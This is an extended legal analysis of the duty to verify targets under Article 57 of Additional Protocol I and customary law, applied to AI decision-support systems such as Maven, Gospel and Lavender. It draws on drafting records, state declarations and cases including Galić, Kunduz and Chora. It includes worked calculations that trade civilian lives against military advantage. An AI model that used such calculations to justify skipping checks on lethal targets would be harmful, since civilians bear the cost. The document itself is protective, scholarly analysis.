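# Feasible precautions in attack and the use of decision-support AI: what armed forces must check, test and report

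## What does the law require before an attack, and what does decision-support AI do?

International humanitarian law, also called the law of war or the law of armed conflict, limits how the parties to an armed conflict may fight. It binds both sides, regardless of who started the war or why they are fighting. Much of it is in the four Geneva Conventions of 1949 and Additional Protocol I, a treaty that states added in 1977 and that covers bombing, shelling and other attacks in detail. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation in Geneva with a special role under the Conventions, publishes these texts and much of the commentary on them.

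The ICRC's online casebook lists three cardinal rules that every lawful attack must meet. Distinction requires an attacker to aim only at combatants and military objectives, though civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in the fighting. Proportionality forbids an attack on a lawful target when the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Precaution requires the attacker to find out beforehand what the target is and who is near it, and then to choose a way of attacking that spares civilians as far as possible.

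Article 52 of the Protocol sets a two-part test for whether an object is a military objective. The object must make an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying or capturing it must offer a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A school can meet that test when soldiers move in and stop meeting it when they leave. If doubt remains about the use of a school, a house or a place of worship, the attacker must presume that the use is civilian. Article 50 has a similar rule for people.

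### Article 57, part by part

Article 57 of the *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* sets out the duty of precaution. Its first paragraph requires that in military operations, "constant care shall be taken to spare the civilian population" (Article 57(1)). Quéguiner, then a legal adviser at the ICRC, argues in *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities* (2006) that this sentence has force of its own, although lawyers often treat it as a preamble. The wording supports his view. The second paragraph applies to "attacks", meaning acts of violence against the enemy, while the first applies to "military operations", which also include troop movements, manoeuvres and other activity with a view to combat. The first paragraph can therefore create duties where the second does not apply. A force may load its databases and set up its targeting tools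 long before anyone plans a particular strike, and constant care is the part of Article 57 that most plausibly covers that stage.

The next duty, verification, is at the centre of the debate about AI. Those who plan or decide upon an attack must "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective and has no special protection, such as hospitals have (Article 57(2)(a)(i)). Quéguiner stresses that this is a duty of conduct rather than result, so a commander who checked properly and was deceived has not necessarily broken it. On this account, attacking a building on mere suspicion is itself a violation, even if the building turns out to have been an ammunition store. An attacker who is in doubt must get more information first, and if time has passed since the decision, someone must check that the target has not changed.

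Commanders seldom see the target themselves. They rely on analysts, satellites, drones and informants, and Quéguiner divides responsibility among the people involved. The intelligence service is responsible for unreliable information. Those who plan and decide on the attack are responsible if they have good intelligence but reach a wrong decision through incompetence, negligence or bad faith. When software becomes part of this process, someone must still be responsible for its reliability, but Article 57, which dates from 1977, does not specify who.

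Besides verifying the target, the attacker must "take all feasible precautions in the choice of means and methods of attack" to avoid or at least minimise incidental harm to civilians (Article 57(2)(a)(ii)). "Means" refers to weapons and "methods" to tactics, so the duty covers both the size of the bomb and the hour of the strike. An article in JUSTICE, a journal of the International Association of Jewish Lawyers and Jurists, gives the example of Israel's 2025 operation against Iran, in which the Israeli military scheduled attacks on weapons factories at night. The next clause, Article 57(2)(a)(iii), repeats the rule of proportionality by requiring planners to refrain from an attack that would break it.

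Even after ordering a strike, an attacker must call it off or suspend it once it is clear that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive (Article 57(2)(b)). The article also requires the attacker to give civilians effective advance warning unless circumstances do not permit it, and to choose the target that endangers civilians least when several offer a similar advantage.

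The duties to verify and to choose means with care fall on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". When they joined the treaty, some states declared that certain precautions concern only commanders above a given level. A more natural reading is that a precaution binds anyone with the authority and practical ability to take it, which would include a fairly junior officer who approves strikes from a list. The duty to cancel is not limited to specified people, so it can also apply to the pilot or missile crew who notice that something is wrong.

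### States outside the treaty

The United States and Israel never became parties to Additional Protocol I, and JUSTICE notes that Iran did not either. Customary law can still bind these states to the same duty. Its rules apply to all states because states in general follow them and regard them as law.

Verification is widely held to be such a rule. Henckaerts's *List of Customary Rules of International Humanitarian Law*, which summarises a long ICRC study of state practice, lists it as Rule 16 and marks it as applying both in wars between states and in conflicts with or among armed groups. In the study itself, *Precautions in Attack (Rules 15–21)* (Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck, 2005) reaches the same conclusion about constant care and feasible precautions in general, and notes that no state has made a reservation to Article 57(1). The treaty places the duty to verify on those who plan or decide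 on an attack, while Rule 16 places it on "each party to the conflict". Rule 16's wording more easily covers an armed force that buys a targeting system, tests it badly and gives it to its planners, because the people who tested it may never plan an attack.

The ICRC would like the rules of custom to be strong, so the position of the states outside the treaty counts for more. The United States accepts a duty to verify. In July 2023, according to its *Defense Department Updates Its Law of War Manual*, the Department of Defense added a section to its legal manual on the obligation to take feasible precautions to verify that potential targets are military objectives. *The Department of Defense Updates the Law of War Manual* (2024), a note in the American Journal of International Law, records that some scholars objected to the update, mainly to its presumption of civilian status in cases of doubt.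 The article in JUSTICE describes the Israeli military as taking "all feasible precautions" in attack. The duty therefore applies as custom in the wars where AI targeting tools have drawn most attention, including the one in which a strike hit a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026.

### From finding a target to striking it

The decision-support AI that matters for Article 57 is software that proposes, ranks, locates or assesses targets for a human who decides. Blanchard and Bruun's study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (2025), divides the work of such tools into describing (filtering and flagging information), predicting (for instance, where enemy troops will move) and recommending. Armed forces have used computers for such tasks for decades, in "expert systems" that applied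 rules written by people. The recent concern is about machine learning, in which a program derives its patterns from data, and about large language models, the technology behind chatbots.

Military doctrines divide the targeting process in different ways. Blanchard and Bruun condense these divisions into four phases. In practice, the phases overlap, and later ones lead back to earlier ones.

First, commanders set the campaign's goals. When the study appeared in mid-2025, AI had little direct role in this, though uses such as wargaming may shape goals indirectly.

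In the second phase, staff identify targets, build target lists and match weapons to targets. Much of the controversy concerns this phase. A system can search phone records, movements and other data for people whose pattern of life resembles that of known suspects, and nominate them as targets. It can also rank the nominations, which influences which ones an analyst looks at. One American company has advertised a language-model chatbot, reportedly trained on military doctrine and humanitarian law, to help choose a munition. Some commentators think software could also help protect civilians by mapping critical infrastructure and improving estimates of civilian harm.

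In the third phase, the mission itself, AI can help locate and track a target. Israel's "Where's Daddy?" system reportedly used mobile phone locations to alert operators when a chosen person arrived at a given place. In the fourth phase, software can help assess the damage.

Three systems come up often in this debate. The Maven Smart System, which the American company Palantir builds for the US military, combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence on one screen and marks possible targets. NATO acquired a version in 2025. Gospel, an Israeli system, proposes buildings and other structures for attack. Lavender, also Israeli, reportedly rates individuals by how likely they are to belong to an armed group, though the Israeli military disputes this description. In *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, Dorsey and Bo (2025) use the reported Israeli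 practice since October 2023 as their case study. They argue that such tools increasingly help identify, select and nominate targets and can displace meaningful human involvement, and that people are wrong to think of them as benign aids.

Unlike all of these, an autonomous weapon can identify, select and strike a target with no further human action once someone activates it. It need not contain any AI, and some classifications include landmines. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a combatant will attack unless something intervenes, whereas the same mistake by decision-support AI harms nobody until a person accepts the output and acts on it.

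The line between decision support and autonomous weapons is less clear in practice. Blanchard and Bruun point to the American Patriot missile system, which has a manual mode, in which an operator decides whether to engage a target the system has detected, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages by itself. The same equipment can therefore fall on either side of the line, depending on a setting. There is also no agreed definition to settle where the line falls. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, considers this gap critical as the US military builds AI into its weapons. For the duty to verify, the label probably matters less than whether a person has a real chance to catch a mistake before the strike.

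### How the software and its users go wrong

The two basic mistakes are false positives, where the system wrongly classes a civilian or civilian object as a target, and misses, where it passes over a real target. Many systems score each candidate and propose those above a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases misses, so someone in the armed force has to decide where to set it.

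Misses by a system that looks for enemy fighters are mostly a military problem, but if a system that looks for civilians near a target overlooks a family, the estimate of civilian harm will be too low.

A low error rate can also mislead. Suppose a system assesses 10,000 buildings, of which 100 are military objectives, and correctly flags 90 of those. Its false positive rate, the share of civilian buildings that it wrongly flags, is 1 per cent, so it also flags 99 of the 9,900 civilian buildings. More than half of its 189 proposed targets are therefore civilian. The share of wrong nominations depends on how rare military objectives are among the buildings assessed, so it cannot be calculated from a vendor's accuracy figure alone.

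The human reviewer is supposed to catch those 99, but automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, makes this harder. A reviewer who has seen the system be right many times has some reason to trust it, and may have little else to base a decision on if the screen shows a recommendation without the evidence behind it. Blanchard and Bruun add that the tool's design may create this risk even without a technical fault or user error. The case for decision-support AI over autonomous weapons rests largely on human review, so weak review removes much of the difference between them.

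Article 57 requires commanders to do what is feasible to avoid such errors, not to eliminate them. States and scholars dispute what counts as feasible, but it depends partly on equipment. Quéguiner reads the law as requiring a force to make systematic use of the most effective means of reconnaissance reasonably available to it, but not to own sophisticated ones. Software that can compare a target list with recent satellite images in minutes may let a force make a check that would once have taken its analysts weeks. The same software can also produce targets faster than anyone can review them, and the ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* (2026) warn that AI and other new military technologies often increase the risks to civilians. According to *Applying precautions in target verification with AI decision support systems*, legal discussion of verification with these tools has so far concentrated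 on how long operators have to decide, what they know and how biased they are. Much about the armed force's own duties remains unsettled, including whether it must make the wider checks that AI allows before an attack, and whether it must check the AI as well.

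## How have states, courts and scholars read the word "feasible"?

States negotiated Additional Protocol I at a diplomatic conference in Geneva between 1974 and 1977. They worked from an ICRC draft that offered two versions of the clause on checking targets. In one, those who planned an attack "shall ensure" that the target was a military objective, while the other required them to "take all reasonable steps to ensure" it. The final treaty uses the word "feasible" instead and does not define it.

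### Why the drafters chose "feasible"

Delegates argued over the two versions in February 1975, according to the summary records of the conference, which lawyers cite by its French initials, CDDH. The British delegate, Sir David Hughes-Morgan, thought that "shall ensure" was unrealistic because it implied an absolute obligation. Australia's delegate also objected to an absolute responsibility, and Canada's pointed out that absolute certainty was impossible. Finland and the Soviet Union preferred "shall ensure". Finland's delegate said it protected civilians better, but admitted that it might cause practical difficulties. East Germany had proposed that attackers "shall make sure" that their targets were not civilian, according to the CDDH volume of amendments.

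The Belgian delegate, Genot, classed precautions in attack as what civil law calls obligations as to means, or duties of conduct. The wording "shall ensure" would have made verification a duty of result.

According to the CDDH committee's report, most representatives preferred "feasible" to "reasonable" and intended it to mean "practicable or practically possible". They spent much time and effort on this paragraph but agreed on the rest of the article fairly quickly. The committee adopted the article on 14 March 1975 by 66 votes to none, with three abstentions.

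The report gives no reason for the preference, but an exchange about another clause offers a clue. The ICRC's draft told attackers to cancel an attack "if possible" once it became apparent that the target was not a military one. Several delegations wanted to delete "if possible" as too vague or too lax. This surprised the American delegate, Reed, who regarded a duty to act "if possible" as the highest degree of obligation. He warned that without those words some legal systems would require only what was reasonable in the circumstances. A duty to do what is possible does seem stricter, since a reasonable person may decline to do something possible if the burden is too great. "Feasible" is closer in meaning to "possible" than to "reasonable". The exchange is weak evidence, though, since Reed himself preferred "reasonable steps" in the clause on verification.

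The adopted text of Article 57 gives firmer support for distinguishing "feasible" from "reasonable". Article 57(4) requires "all reasonable precautions" in operations at sea or in the air, and the *Tallinn Manual*, an expert restatement of the law on cyber operations, treats this as a different standard from feasibility. The drafters are unlikely to have used two words in one article if they had meant the same thing by both.

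### What states have said it means

The full conference adopted the article on 27 May 1977 by 90 votes to none, with four abstentions. France, which had asked for the vote, feared that the article could hinder self-defence. The text did not define "feasible", so delegations put their own definitions on record, and the CDDH volume for that day shows that these differed slightly. The United Kingdom, the United States, West Germany, Canada and Turkey took the word to mean what was practicable in the circumstances at the time, including those relevant to "the success of military operations". The Netherlands also referred to all the circumstances at the time, but did not mention military success. India said that the article did not require a party to do anything beyond its means or capability. Italy mentioned the available information and "the imperative needs of national defence".

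Some delegations already thought the wording too loose. Iran's delegate said that it introduced uncertainty and subjective judgement, and Afghanistan wanted more specific guidance for commanders in the field, especially junior ones. Documents about the negotiations, held by the National Security Archive, record that the US Joint Staff thought it was not "feasible" to protect civilians in a "general nuclear war". This supports the delegations' concern, because if planners judge feasibility against an operation whose scale they have already decided, a large enough operation can remove the duty entirely.

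Most lawyers now quote a definition that came later. Griffiths (2021), in *Feasible precautions during urban attacks*, finds it in two protocols to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons. One protocol covers incendiary weapons, and the other, which states amended in 1996, covers mines and booby-traps. Both define feasible precautions as those that are "practicable or practically possible", given "all circumstances ruling at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations". The protocol on mines also lists some of these circumstances, including whether the force has alternatives to a minefield.

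This version omits the phrase about the success of military operations and adds humanitarian considerations. Belgium, Canada and the United Kingdom used the newer wording in their statements on joining Additional Protocol I, as Griffiths notes, and Germany did the same. Canada, Germany and the United Kingdom had all referred to military success in 1977, so this was a change of position for them, at least on paper. Algeria's statement on joining refers to the circumstances and to the information and means available at the time, but doesn't mention military considerations.

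These statements come mostly from members of NATO. When Gaudreau (2003) collected the reservations in *The reservations to the Protocols additional to the Geneva Conventions*, 160 states were party to the Protocol, and the great majority had said nothing about the word "feasible". But the definition is also treaty text for the states that accepted the weapons protocols, and according to Griffiths, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia recognised it as states' established position in the case against Stanislav Galić, the general who commanded the Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo.

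Some states' limits on the level of command also matter here, because a battalion headquarters can call for a drone or ask another agency for its files, while a platoon under fire usually cannot. Switzerland's reservation, quoted in a talk published by the IIHL (2021), an institute in Sanremo, confined the obligations to commanders "at the battalion level and above". Switzerland withdrew the reservation in 2005.

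Military manuals turn the definition into advice. The 2004 British manual tells a commander who is verifying a target to consider whether he can check it personally, what the intelligence reports and aerial or satellite pictures show, what his rules of engagement say, and what risks checking would create for his own forces. The July 2023 version of the US Department of Defense's *Law of War Manual* uses nearly the same definition as the weapons protocols, but describes the standard as one of due regard or diligence rather than an absolute requirement to do everything possible. It then lists what a commander may take into account: the effect on the mission, the risk to the force, the likely humanitarian benefit, the time, resources or money the precaution would take, and whether it would close off other options. For example, a commander may find a precaution infeasible because it would make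 the mission more likely to fail. This is close to the American statement of 1977, and it gives a commander more grounds for skipping a check than the British list does.

### The Red Cross commentary and the fear of a loophole

Claude Pilloud and Jean Pictet wrote the part on Article 57 in the ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Protocol. They did not think that relying on other people's information reduced commanders' responsibility. In their view, even a slight doubt obliges those who decide on an attack to call for more information and, if need be, order further reconnaissance (paragraph 2195). They also wanted a serious check on the information's accuracy, since the enemy may set up fake targets or camouflage real ones.

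Pilloud and Pictet objected to the definition that several states had given in 1977 because its reference to the success of military operations seemed to them too broad (paragraph 2198). They argued that anyone could invoke success in general and end up neglecting the duty altogether. They also could not see how identifying a target in good time would endanger an operation.

The worry was justified, and the newer definition only partly meets it. "Military considerations" can be read at least as broadly as "the success of military operations", although humanitarian considerations now stand beside it. But Pilloud and Pictet underestimated the risks of checking. A reconnaissance flight can warn the enemy or get a crew killed, and delay can let a real target escape. Their point about timing is stronger, because many checks that would be dangerous or impossible an hour before a strike are easy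 a month before it. Griffiths, who writes as an army major and has more sympathy with the military side, accepts that feasibility depends on earlier planning as well as the immediate battlefield situation.

### Weighing costs, or asking what is possible

The agreed definition tells planners to consider both humanitarian and military matters without telling them how. Two readings have emerged.

Renato Wolf gives a clear account of the weighing reading in *Applying precautions in target verification with AI decision support systems*. No state may plead that the ban on deliberately attacking civilian objects is too burdensome to obey. Wolf thinks the duty to verify is different, because the word "feasible" lets states take military disadvantages into account. Checks slow operations, use resources, put troops at risk and allow some real targets to escape. Wolf weighs these disadvantages against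 the number of civilians a check would save from death or injury, and treats the check as feasible when that benefit is greater. The result depends on how many mistakes there are to catch. A measure that halves the share of wrong nominations removes ten mistakes from every hundred proposals if two in ten proposed targets are civilian, but only one from every two hundred if one in a hundred is civilian. Wolf accepts that the military disadvantages might justify omitting the measure in the second case.

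On the practical-possibility reading, planners must make a check if they can do so and still carry out the attack, and ordinary inconvenience does not excuse them. They may weigh the burden of a check only where it would defeat the attack, expose troops to serious danger or add almost nothing to what they already know. The choice of "feasible" over "reasonable" supports this reading, as does the Dutch statement of 1977.

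A simple case shows where the two readings differ. An informant reports that a house is a rocket store. The planners think there is a 10 per cent chance that the informant is wrong and that a family of six lives there, all of whom the strike would kill. A low pass by a drone would reveal such a mistake eight times in ten, so on average it would save 0.1 × 0.8 × 6 = 0.48 lives per strike. If the pass carries only a slight risk of alerting the guards, both readings require it.

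Now suppose that better intelligence cuts the chance of a mistake to 1 per cent, and that the drone's noise would lead the guards to move the rockets one time in five. The expected saving falls to 0.048 lives, or about one life in every 21 such strikes. The planners may well skip the pass under the weighing reading, particularly if the rockets threaten a town, but they must still make it under the practical-possibility reading, because four times out of five they can check the house and attack it afterwards.

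If the guards would certainly move the rockets, the result can flip. The practical-possibility reading no longer requires the pass, since it would defeat the attack. The weighing reading may still require it, if the rockets are few and the chance of a mistake is high. So neither reading is stricter across the board. (With a high chance of a mistake, the separate rule on doubt would come in, and the planners would have to presume that the house was a home.)

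Weighing a check's benefit against its burden requires an estimate of how likely the planners are to be wrong, which is what the check is meant to establish. A commander who trusts a bad source will put that chance near zero and conclude that checking is not worth the trouble. There is also no common unit for lives and military advantage, a difficulty the ICRC's representative acknowledged when he introduced the rule of proportionality in the 1975 debate. Still, weighing is stricter than it sounds. Wolf's test requires any check whose benefit exceeds its burden, even slightly, whereas proportionality forbids only "excessive" civilian harm.

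Reading "feasible" as "practically possible" makes it hard to tell when planners have checked enough, because they can nearly always check again. It also gives little meaning to the words "military considerations", which most states that have defined the term included, or replaced with something similar.

"Feasible" should probably be read first as "possible", with military disadvantage treated as an exception. If planners can make a check, the law presumably requires it, and an attacker who omits it should be able to give a specific military reason. This reading fits the word the drafters chose and takes account of what states have said since. Griffiths's examples largely fit it too. Dust, smoke or air defences may rule out drones, but a force that cannot use them must still consider other ways of getting the information, such as sending ground troops to look.

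### The reasonable commander and the rule against hindsight

The usual standard for judging planners' decisions afterwards is the reasonable military commander. Griffiths writes that planners cannot rely on feasibility to justify conduct inconsistent with what one would expect of such a commander in the same circumstances. An honest belief that the target was lawful is therefore not enough if no competent officer would have formed it on that evidence. The comparison is with an officer in the same place, with the same equipment and under the same pressure, rather than with a lawyer reviewing the file afterwards. Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, argues that Article 57 prescribes an analysis but does not require a human to perform it. Even if he is right, someone must still determine what a sound analysis would have found.

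The rule against judging commanders in hindsight is older than the Protocol. After the Second World War, an American military tribunal at Nuremberg tried Lothar Rendulic, a German general who had devastated the Norwegian province of Finnmark because he expected a Soviet advance that never came. The tribunal acquitted him on that charge, holding that even if he was mistaken, the situation as it appeared to him at the time could justify an honest decision that the destruction was necessary.

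In 1977 the United States and West Germany stated that commanders must base their decisions on their assessment of the information from all sources available to them at the relevant time. When Canada joined, it added that nobody may judge such decisions by information that came to light later.

Much depends on which information counts as "available". Austria's statement refers to the information "actually available" to the commander, while the British and Canadian statements refer to information "reasonably available". Suppose a clinic has moved into a former barracks, and its new address is on a public map the planners never opened. They could easily have found the address, so it was reasonably available even though they did not actually have it. The British and Canadian wording, which covers what planners should have known as well as what they knew, must be the better one for verification,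 because Article 57 obliges planners to look for information and that obligation would be empty if failing to look were a defence. The trial judges in the Galić case took a similar approach to proportionality, asking what a "reasonably well-informed person" in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, would have expected.

### How judges and inquiries have applied the standard

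On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign over Kosovo, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people and injuring about fifteen. The intended target was the headquarters of the Yugoslav army's procurement directorate. American intelligence officers had the directorate's street address, but they estimated its position with a method meant for land navigation and identified the wrong building. The databases that should have flagged the embassy still listed it at an old address, and nobody who reviewed the target noticed either error.

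A committee that advised the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia tribunal reviewed the campaign in 2000. Paragraph 29 of its report, still among the most quoted statements of the standard, describes the duty to do everything feasible as "high but not absolute". Commanders must set up an effective system for gathering and evaluating intelligence about targets, and must direct their forces to use available technical means to identify targets properly. Commanders and aircrews need some discretion over which resources to use. If precautions have worked in a very high percentage of cases, a few failures do not necessarily show that they are generally inadequate. The committee did not fault the aircrew that bombed the embassy, because others had given them the wrong target. It also thought it inappropriate to hold senior leaders criminally responsible when officials of another agency had given them wrong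 information, and it advised against an investigation.

The committee was deciding whether to recommend a criminal investigation, and its answer does not settle whether the United States did everything feasible. An out-of-date database that passes through several reviews seems like a weakness that an effective intelligence system should catch. As for the remark about percentages, a good overall record is evidence that a system is sound, but it cannot show that planners made the feasible checks on a particular building. The planners mistook the embassy for another building; nobody had decided that an embassy was a lawful target. Wolf therefore concludes that the duty to verify must cover finding the right building as well as deciding what kind of building may lawfully be attacked.

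The Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission, an arbitral body the two states set up after their 1998–2000 war, applied the standard to a state rather than to individuals. On 5 June 1998 Eritrean aircraft attacked the airport at Mekele in northern Ethiopia, but two of them dropped cluster bombs on the neighbourhood around the Ayder school. Ethiopia counted 53 civilians dead, 12 of them schoolchildren, and 185 wounded. It argued that two pilots in succession could not have hit the same wrong place by accident.

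In its 2004 award, the Commission did not accept that Eritrea had aimed at civilians. The airport was an obvious military target, and Eritrea had nothing to gain from bombing a school. There were also innocent explanations: ground crews with very little experience might have loaded the same wrong data into the aiming computers of both aircraft, or one pilot might have released his bombs too early and the next might have aimed at the smoke. The Commission did not dispute the usual definition of "feasible", and it did not blame Eritrea for using inexperienced people when it had few others. It still held Eritrea liable, because the number of bombing runs that had gone so far astray indicated a lack of essential care, and because Eritrea had then failed to take proper steps to prevent a repetition.

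The Commission used the result as evidence of how carefully Eritrea had prepared, much as a court might infer bad maintenance when two lorries from the same depot lose their brakes on the same morning. This was not hindsight, because the Commission did not blame anyone for lacking facts that emerged later. The award matters for software because a wrong entry in a computer was a plausible cause of the deaths, and the Commission held Eritrea liable without establishing which explanation was true.

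In December 2006, Israel's Supreme Court ruled on the policy of killing suspected members of armed groups. It refused to declare such killings always lawful or always unlawful. The judgment is about when civilians who take a direct part in hostilities lose their protection, not about the word "feasible", but Aharon Barak's leading opinion set demanding conditions on verification. The army needs well-founded and thoroughly verified information about the person's identity and activities, and bears a heavy burden of proof. If there is doubt, it must verify carefully before it attacks. It may not kill a suspect if it can use a less harmful means, such as arrest, and after each attack it must hold a thorough and independent investigation into whether it identified the right person. On professional military questions, the court would ask only whether a reasonable commander could have made the decision.

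In September 2009 a German colonel, Georg Klein, ordered American aircraft to bomb two fuel tankers that the Taliban had stolen near Kunduz, Afghanistan. An informant had repeatedly said that only insurgents were there, but many villagers had come to collect fuel, and the bombs killed dozens of civilians. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected claims by the victims' relatives in 2016. It held that German law on state liability did not cover military operations of this kind abroad, and that in any case Klein had breached no duty, because he had used the means of reconnaissance available to him and could not have recognised that civilians were present. The decision is open to criticism because the pilots had offered to fly low over the tankers to scatter the crowd, and Klein had declined. The low pass was plainly possible, but it would have given the insurgents a chance to escape, so the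 two readings of "feasible" could well lead to different conclusions about whether it was feasible.

The District Court of The Hague reached the opposite result in November 2022. During the battle of Chora in June 2007, Dutch forces had bombed a walled farm compound at night and killed members of the families who lived there. The Dutch state said that the Taliban had been using the compound and that fire had come from it. The court found that the state had not adequately shown that the commander had enough information for a reasonable commander to regard the compound as a military objective when the bombs fell. The reports of fire were many hours old by then, and the state could not point to enough recent information that fighters were still inside. The court held the attack unlawful and the state liable to the surviving relatives. Klein's information was wrong, but it was recent and he had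 asked for it repeatedly, whereas the Dutch state could not show that anyone had updated the information about the compound at Chora, which might once have been right.

The outcomes differed partly because of who had to prove what. In a criminal case the prosecution must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and the committee on the NATO campaign had to work largely from public sources and NATO's own statements. Ethiopia needed clear and convincing evidence of a breach, but it could rely on the pattern of the bombing. In the Chora case, the relatives brought the claim but could not know what the commander had seen that night, so the court expected the state to explain it.

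The attacker nearly always holds the evidence. Marchant (2019), in *Know Your Enemy*, a doctoral thesis on intelligence standards in targeting, quotes an ICRC report saying that attacks are rarely straightforward to analyse because the facts known to the commander do not become public. Her comparison of three countries found that the United Kingdom was the most secretive about its operations, while the United States releases redacted investigation reports and Germany has had to defend its conduct in court. Secrecy protects an armed force as long as someone else has to prove the case, but once a court asks the force what its planners knew, the force can lose for lack of a record, even if its commander made every feasible check.

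## Do shortages of time, staff or money lower the duty to check?

Whether a check is feasible depends on the circumstances at the time, so a shortage of time, staff or money can reduce what a particular commander is legally required to do. Article 57 doesn't distinguish between causes of shortage, but the cause matters. Sometimes the enemy leaves an attacker only minutes to check. Some forces are too poor or too small to own drones or employ many analysts. Others have plenty of both, but choose to attack faster than their analysts can check, or dismiss the analysts.

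A shortage of time, staff or money does not change the rule on doubt. The word "feasible" limits how much an attacker must do to find out what a target is, but it does not permit an attack on too little evidence. A commander with two minutes to decide may skip a check that takes ten. If she still doubts after two minutes whether a house has a military use, she must presume that it does not and must not attack it.

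### When the enemy sets the clock

Few dispute that the law requires fewer checks when time is short. A mobile missile launcher may stay in the open for only a quarter of an hour, and a platoon under fire from a farmhouse cannot wait for satellite images. But people under pressure must still make the checks they have time for, even if they can only read the information already on their screens.

In July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes, which was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. *From Promise to Peril* (Thompson, Beckerle and Moffett, 2026) attributes the disaster to human error combined with misidentification by the ship's new Aegis air-defence system. The missiles hit about seven minutes after the airliner took off. That left little time for outside help, but the ship's own data showed the aircraft climbing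 while crew members told the captain it was descending. The ship had also followed the gunboats into Iranian waters, so its own actions contributed to the pressure.

Attackers have far less excuse for skipping checks when they plan a strike on a fixed site. A factory will not move, so they can usually postpone the strike until someone has checked the target. Planners can also spread the work over weeks, with one analyst finding out what the building is for and another studying who goes in and out. Only the final look has to be recent. If a check has not been done by the day of the strike, the most likely reason is that nobody scheduled it.

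A fixed building can still contain a fleeting target, such as a general who is there for one meeting. But if planners already knew the address, the time pressure affects only their check that the general is inside, because they could have found out earlier who lives next door.

### What a poor or small force owes

In 1977 India took the view that Article 57 requires nothing beyond a party's means, and this is still roughly the accepted view. All forces must do what is feasible, which is more for a force with satellites than for one with binoculars.

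This seems unfair to civilians who live near a poor force's targets. The rule on doubt removes part of the unfairness, because a militia that can't tell whether a building is a barracks or a school is not allowed to shell it. Poverty should therefore reduce the number of attacks a force can lawfully make, rather than the evidence it needs for each one. The Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission reasoned similarly when it accepted that Eritrea had few experienced people but still held it liable for the bombs that fell around the Ayder school.

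Lack of money is also a weaker excuse for not checking than it was in 1977. In *Speed, Scale and Disregard*, a study for the Norwegian Refugee Council, McAvoy, Rogers and Gillard (2026) count more than 100 states and dozens of armed groups that possess drones. They treat this spread as a danger because drones now kill more civilians than any other weapon in several conflicts. But an armed group that can fly a drone with a camera over a building to bomb it can hardly argue that it had no means of checking the building first.

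Some forces with modest budgets have begun to organise for civilian protection. Thompson and her co-authors report that the Nigerian Air Force announced an action plan on civilian harm in mid-2025 and that Somalia adopted a national policy in April 2026. These steps don't prove that checks have improved, but they make it harder to argue that only rich forces can set up a system for protecting civilians.

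### Time pressure of the attacker's own making

Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for UN talks in Geneva that June, sets out the main argument against accepting self-imposed haste as an excuse. It accepts that feasibility depends on context, including operational constraints, but calls the concept "not infinitely elastic". The briefing argues that a force that chooses an AI-enabled method which leaves too little time for verification cannot use the lack of time to excuse a missing check, because it could then reduce its legal duties by speeding up.

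Article 57 offers some support for treating the tempo of a campaign as a choice that planners must make with civilians in mind, rather than as a given. Attackers must take feasible precautions in choosing their methods, and running a campaign on thousands of rapid machine proposals is plausibly a method.

General international law has a comparable rule. Under the articles on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001, a state cannot plead force majeure if its own conduct caused the situation, or necessity if it contributed to the situation. The analogy is imperfect because those pleas excuse a breach of duty, whereas feasibility determines what the duty is. Still, it would be strange if a state could reduce its duty by creating a shortage that it could not use to excuse a breach.

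The legal scholars Dorsey and Bo list speed, along with cognitive bias and system error, among the things that can distort people's oversight of targeting. In *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, Woodcock and Dorsey (2026) defend "friction", their term for delays that give someone time to doubt a target and check it. They also warn that the standard may drift. If every advanced force reviews targets in seconds, a court may conclude that a reasonable commander would do the same.

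There is a real danger that common practice will lower the standard, but courts can resist it. What other forces do is evidence of what is practicable, and that includes any force that checks more slowly and still fights effectively. Common practice shouldn't settle the matter by itself, especially when the forces that set it benefit from a lower standard.

### The case for speed

Armed forces have good reasons to want to attack quickly. Destroying an enemy's radars and missile launchers early prevents their later use, which can protect the attacker's troops and the towns behind them. Speed can also shorten a war, which may spare civilians on both sides months of bombing, hunger and displacement. The British army presented Project ASGARD, a prototype it tested in Estonia in 2025, as a way to cut targeting from hours or days to minutes and double lethality. According to Human Rights Watch,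 senior American officials gave AI-enabled targeting much of the credit for the pace and scale of the 2026 campaign against Iran.

Supporters of speed can also say that attackers often hurry because delay gives the enemy time to disperse and shoot back. Taken literally, the rule against self-created pressure would cover almost any offensive, because whoever attacks first chooses when to start. It would be odd to deny a commander the usual allowance for fleeting targets just because his own first strikes made the enemy move its launchers.

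A hypothetical example shows how strong the argument from lack of time can be. Suppose an enemy has 40 launchers, each about to fire two missiles at a city, and that one missile in ten gets through and kills five people. Waiting a night for a full check would then lead to 40 deaths. Suppose also that software has identified 40 vehicles as the launchers, that one identification in ten is wrong, and that a quick look catches half the mistakes while a full check catches nine in ten. The full check would prevent an average of 1.6 more mistaken attacks than the quick look, saving eight lives if each mistaken attack would kill five civilians. On these figures, the commander has a strong case for making only the quick look, provided that it leaves no real doubt about the vehicle she attacks.

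If the 40 proposed targets are warehouses, the force may lose nothing by waiting a night, so the need for speed is no reason to skip the full check. That need justifies fewer checks on particular targets, and a force that invokes it for a whole list has to explain why it could not delay attacking the warehouses.

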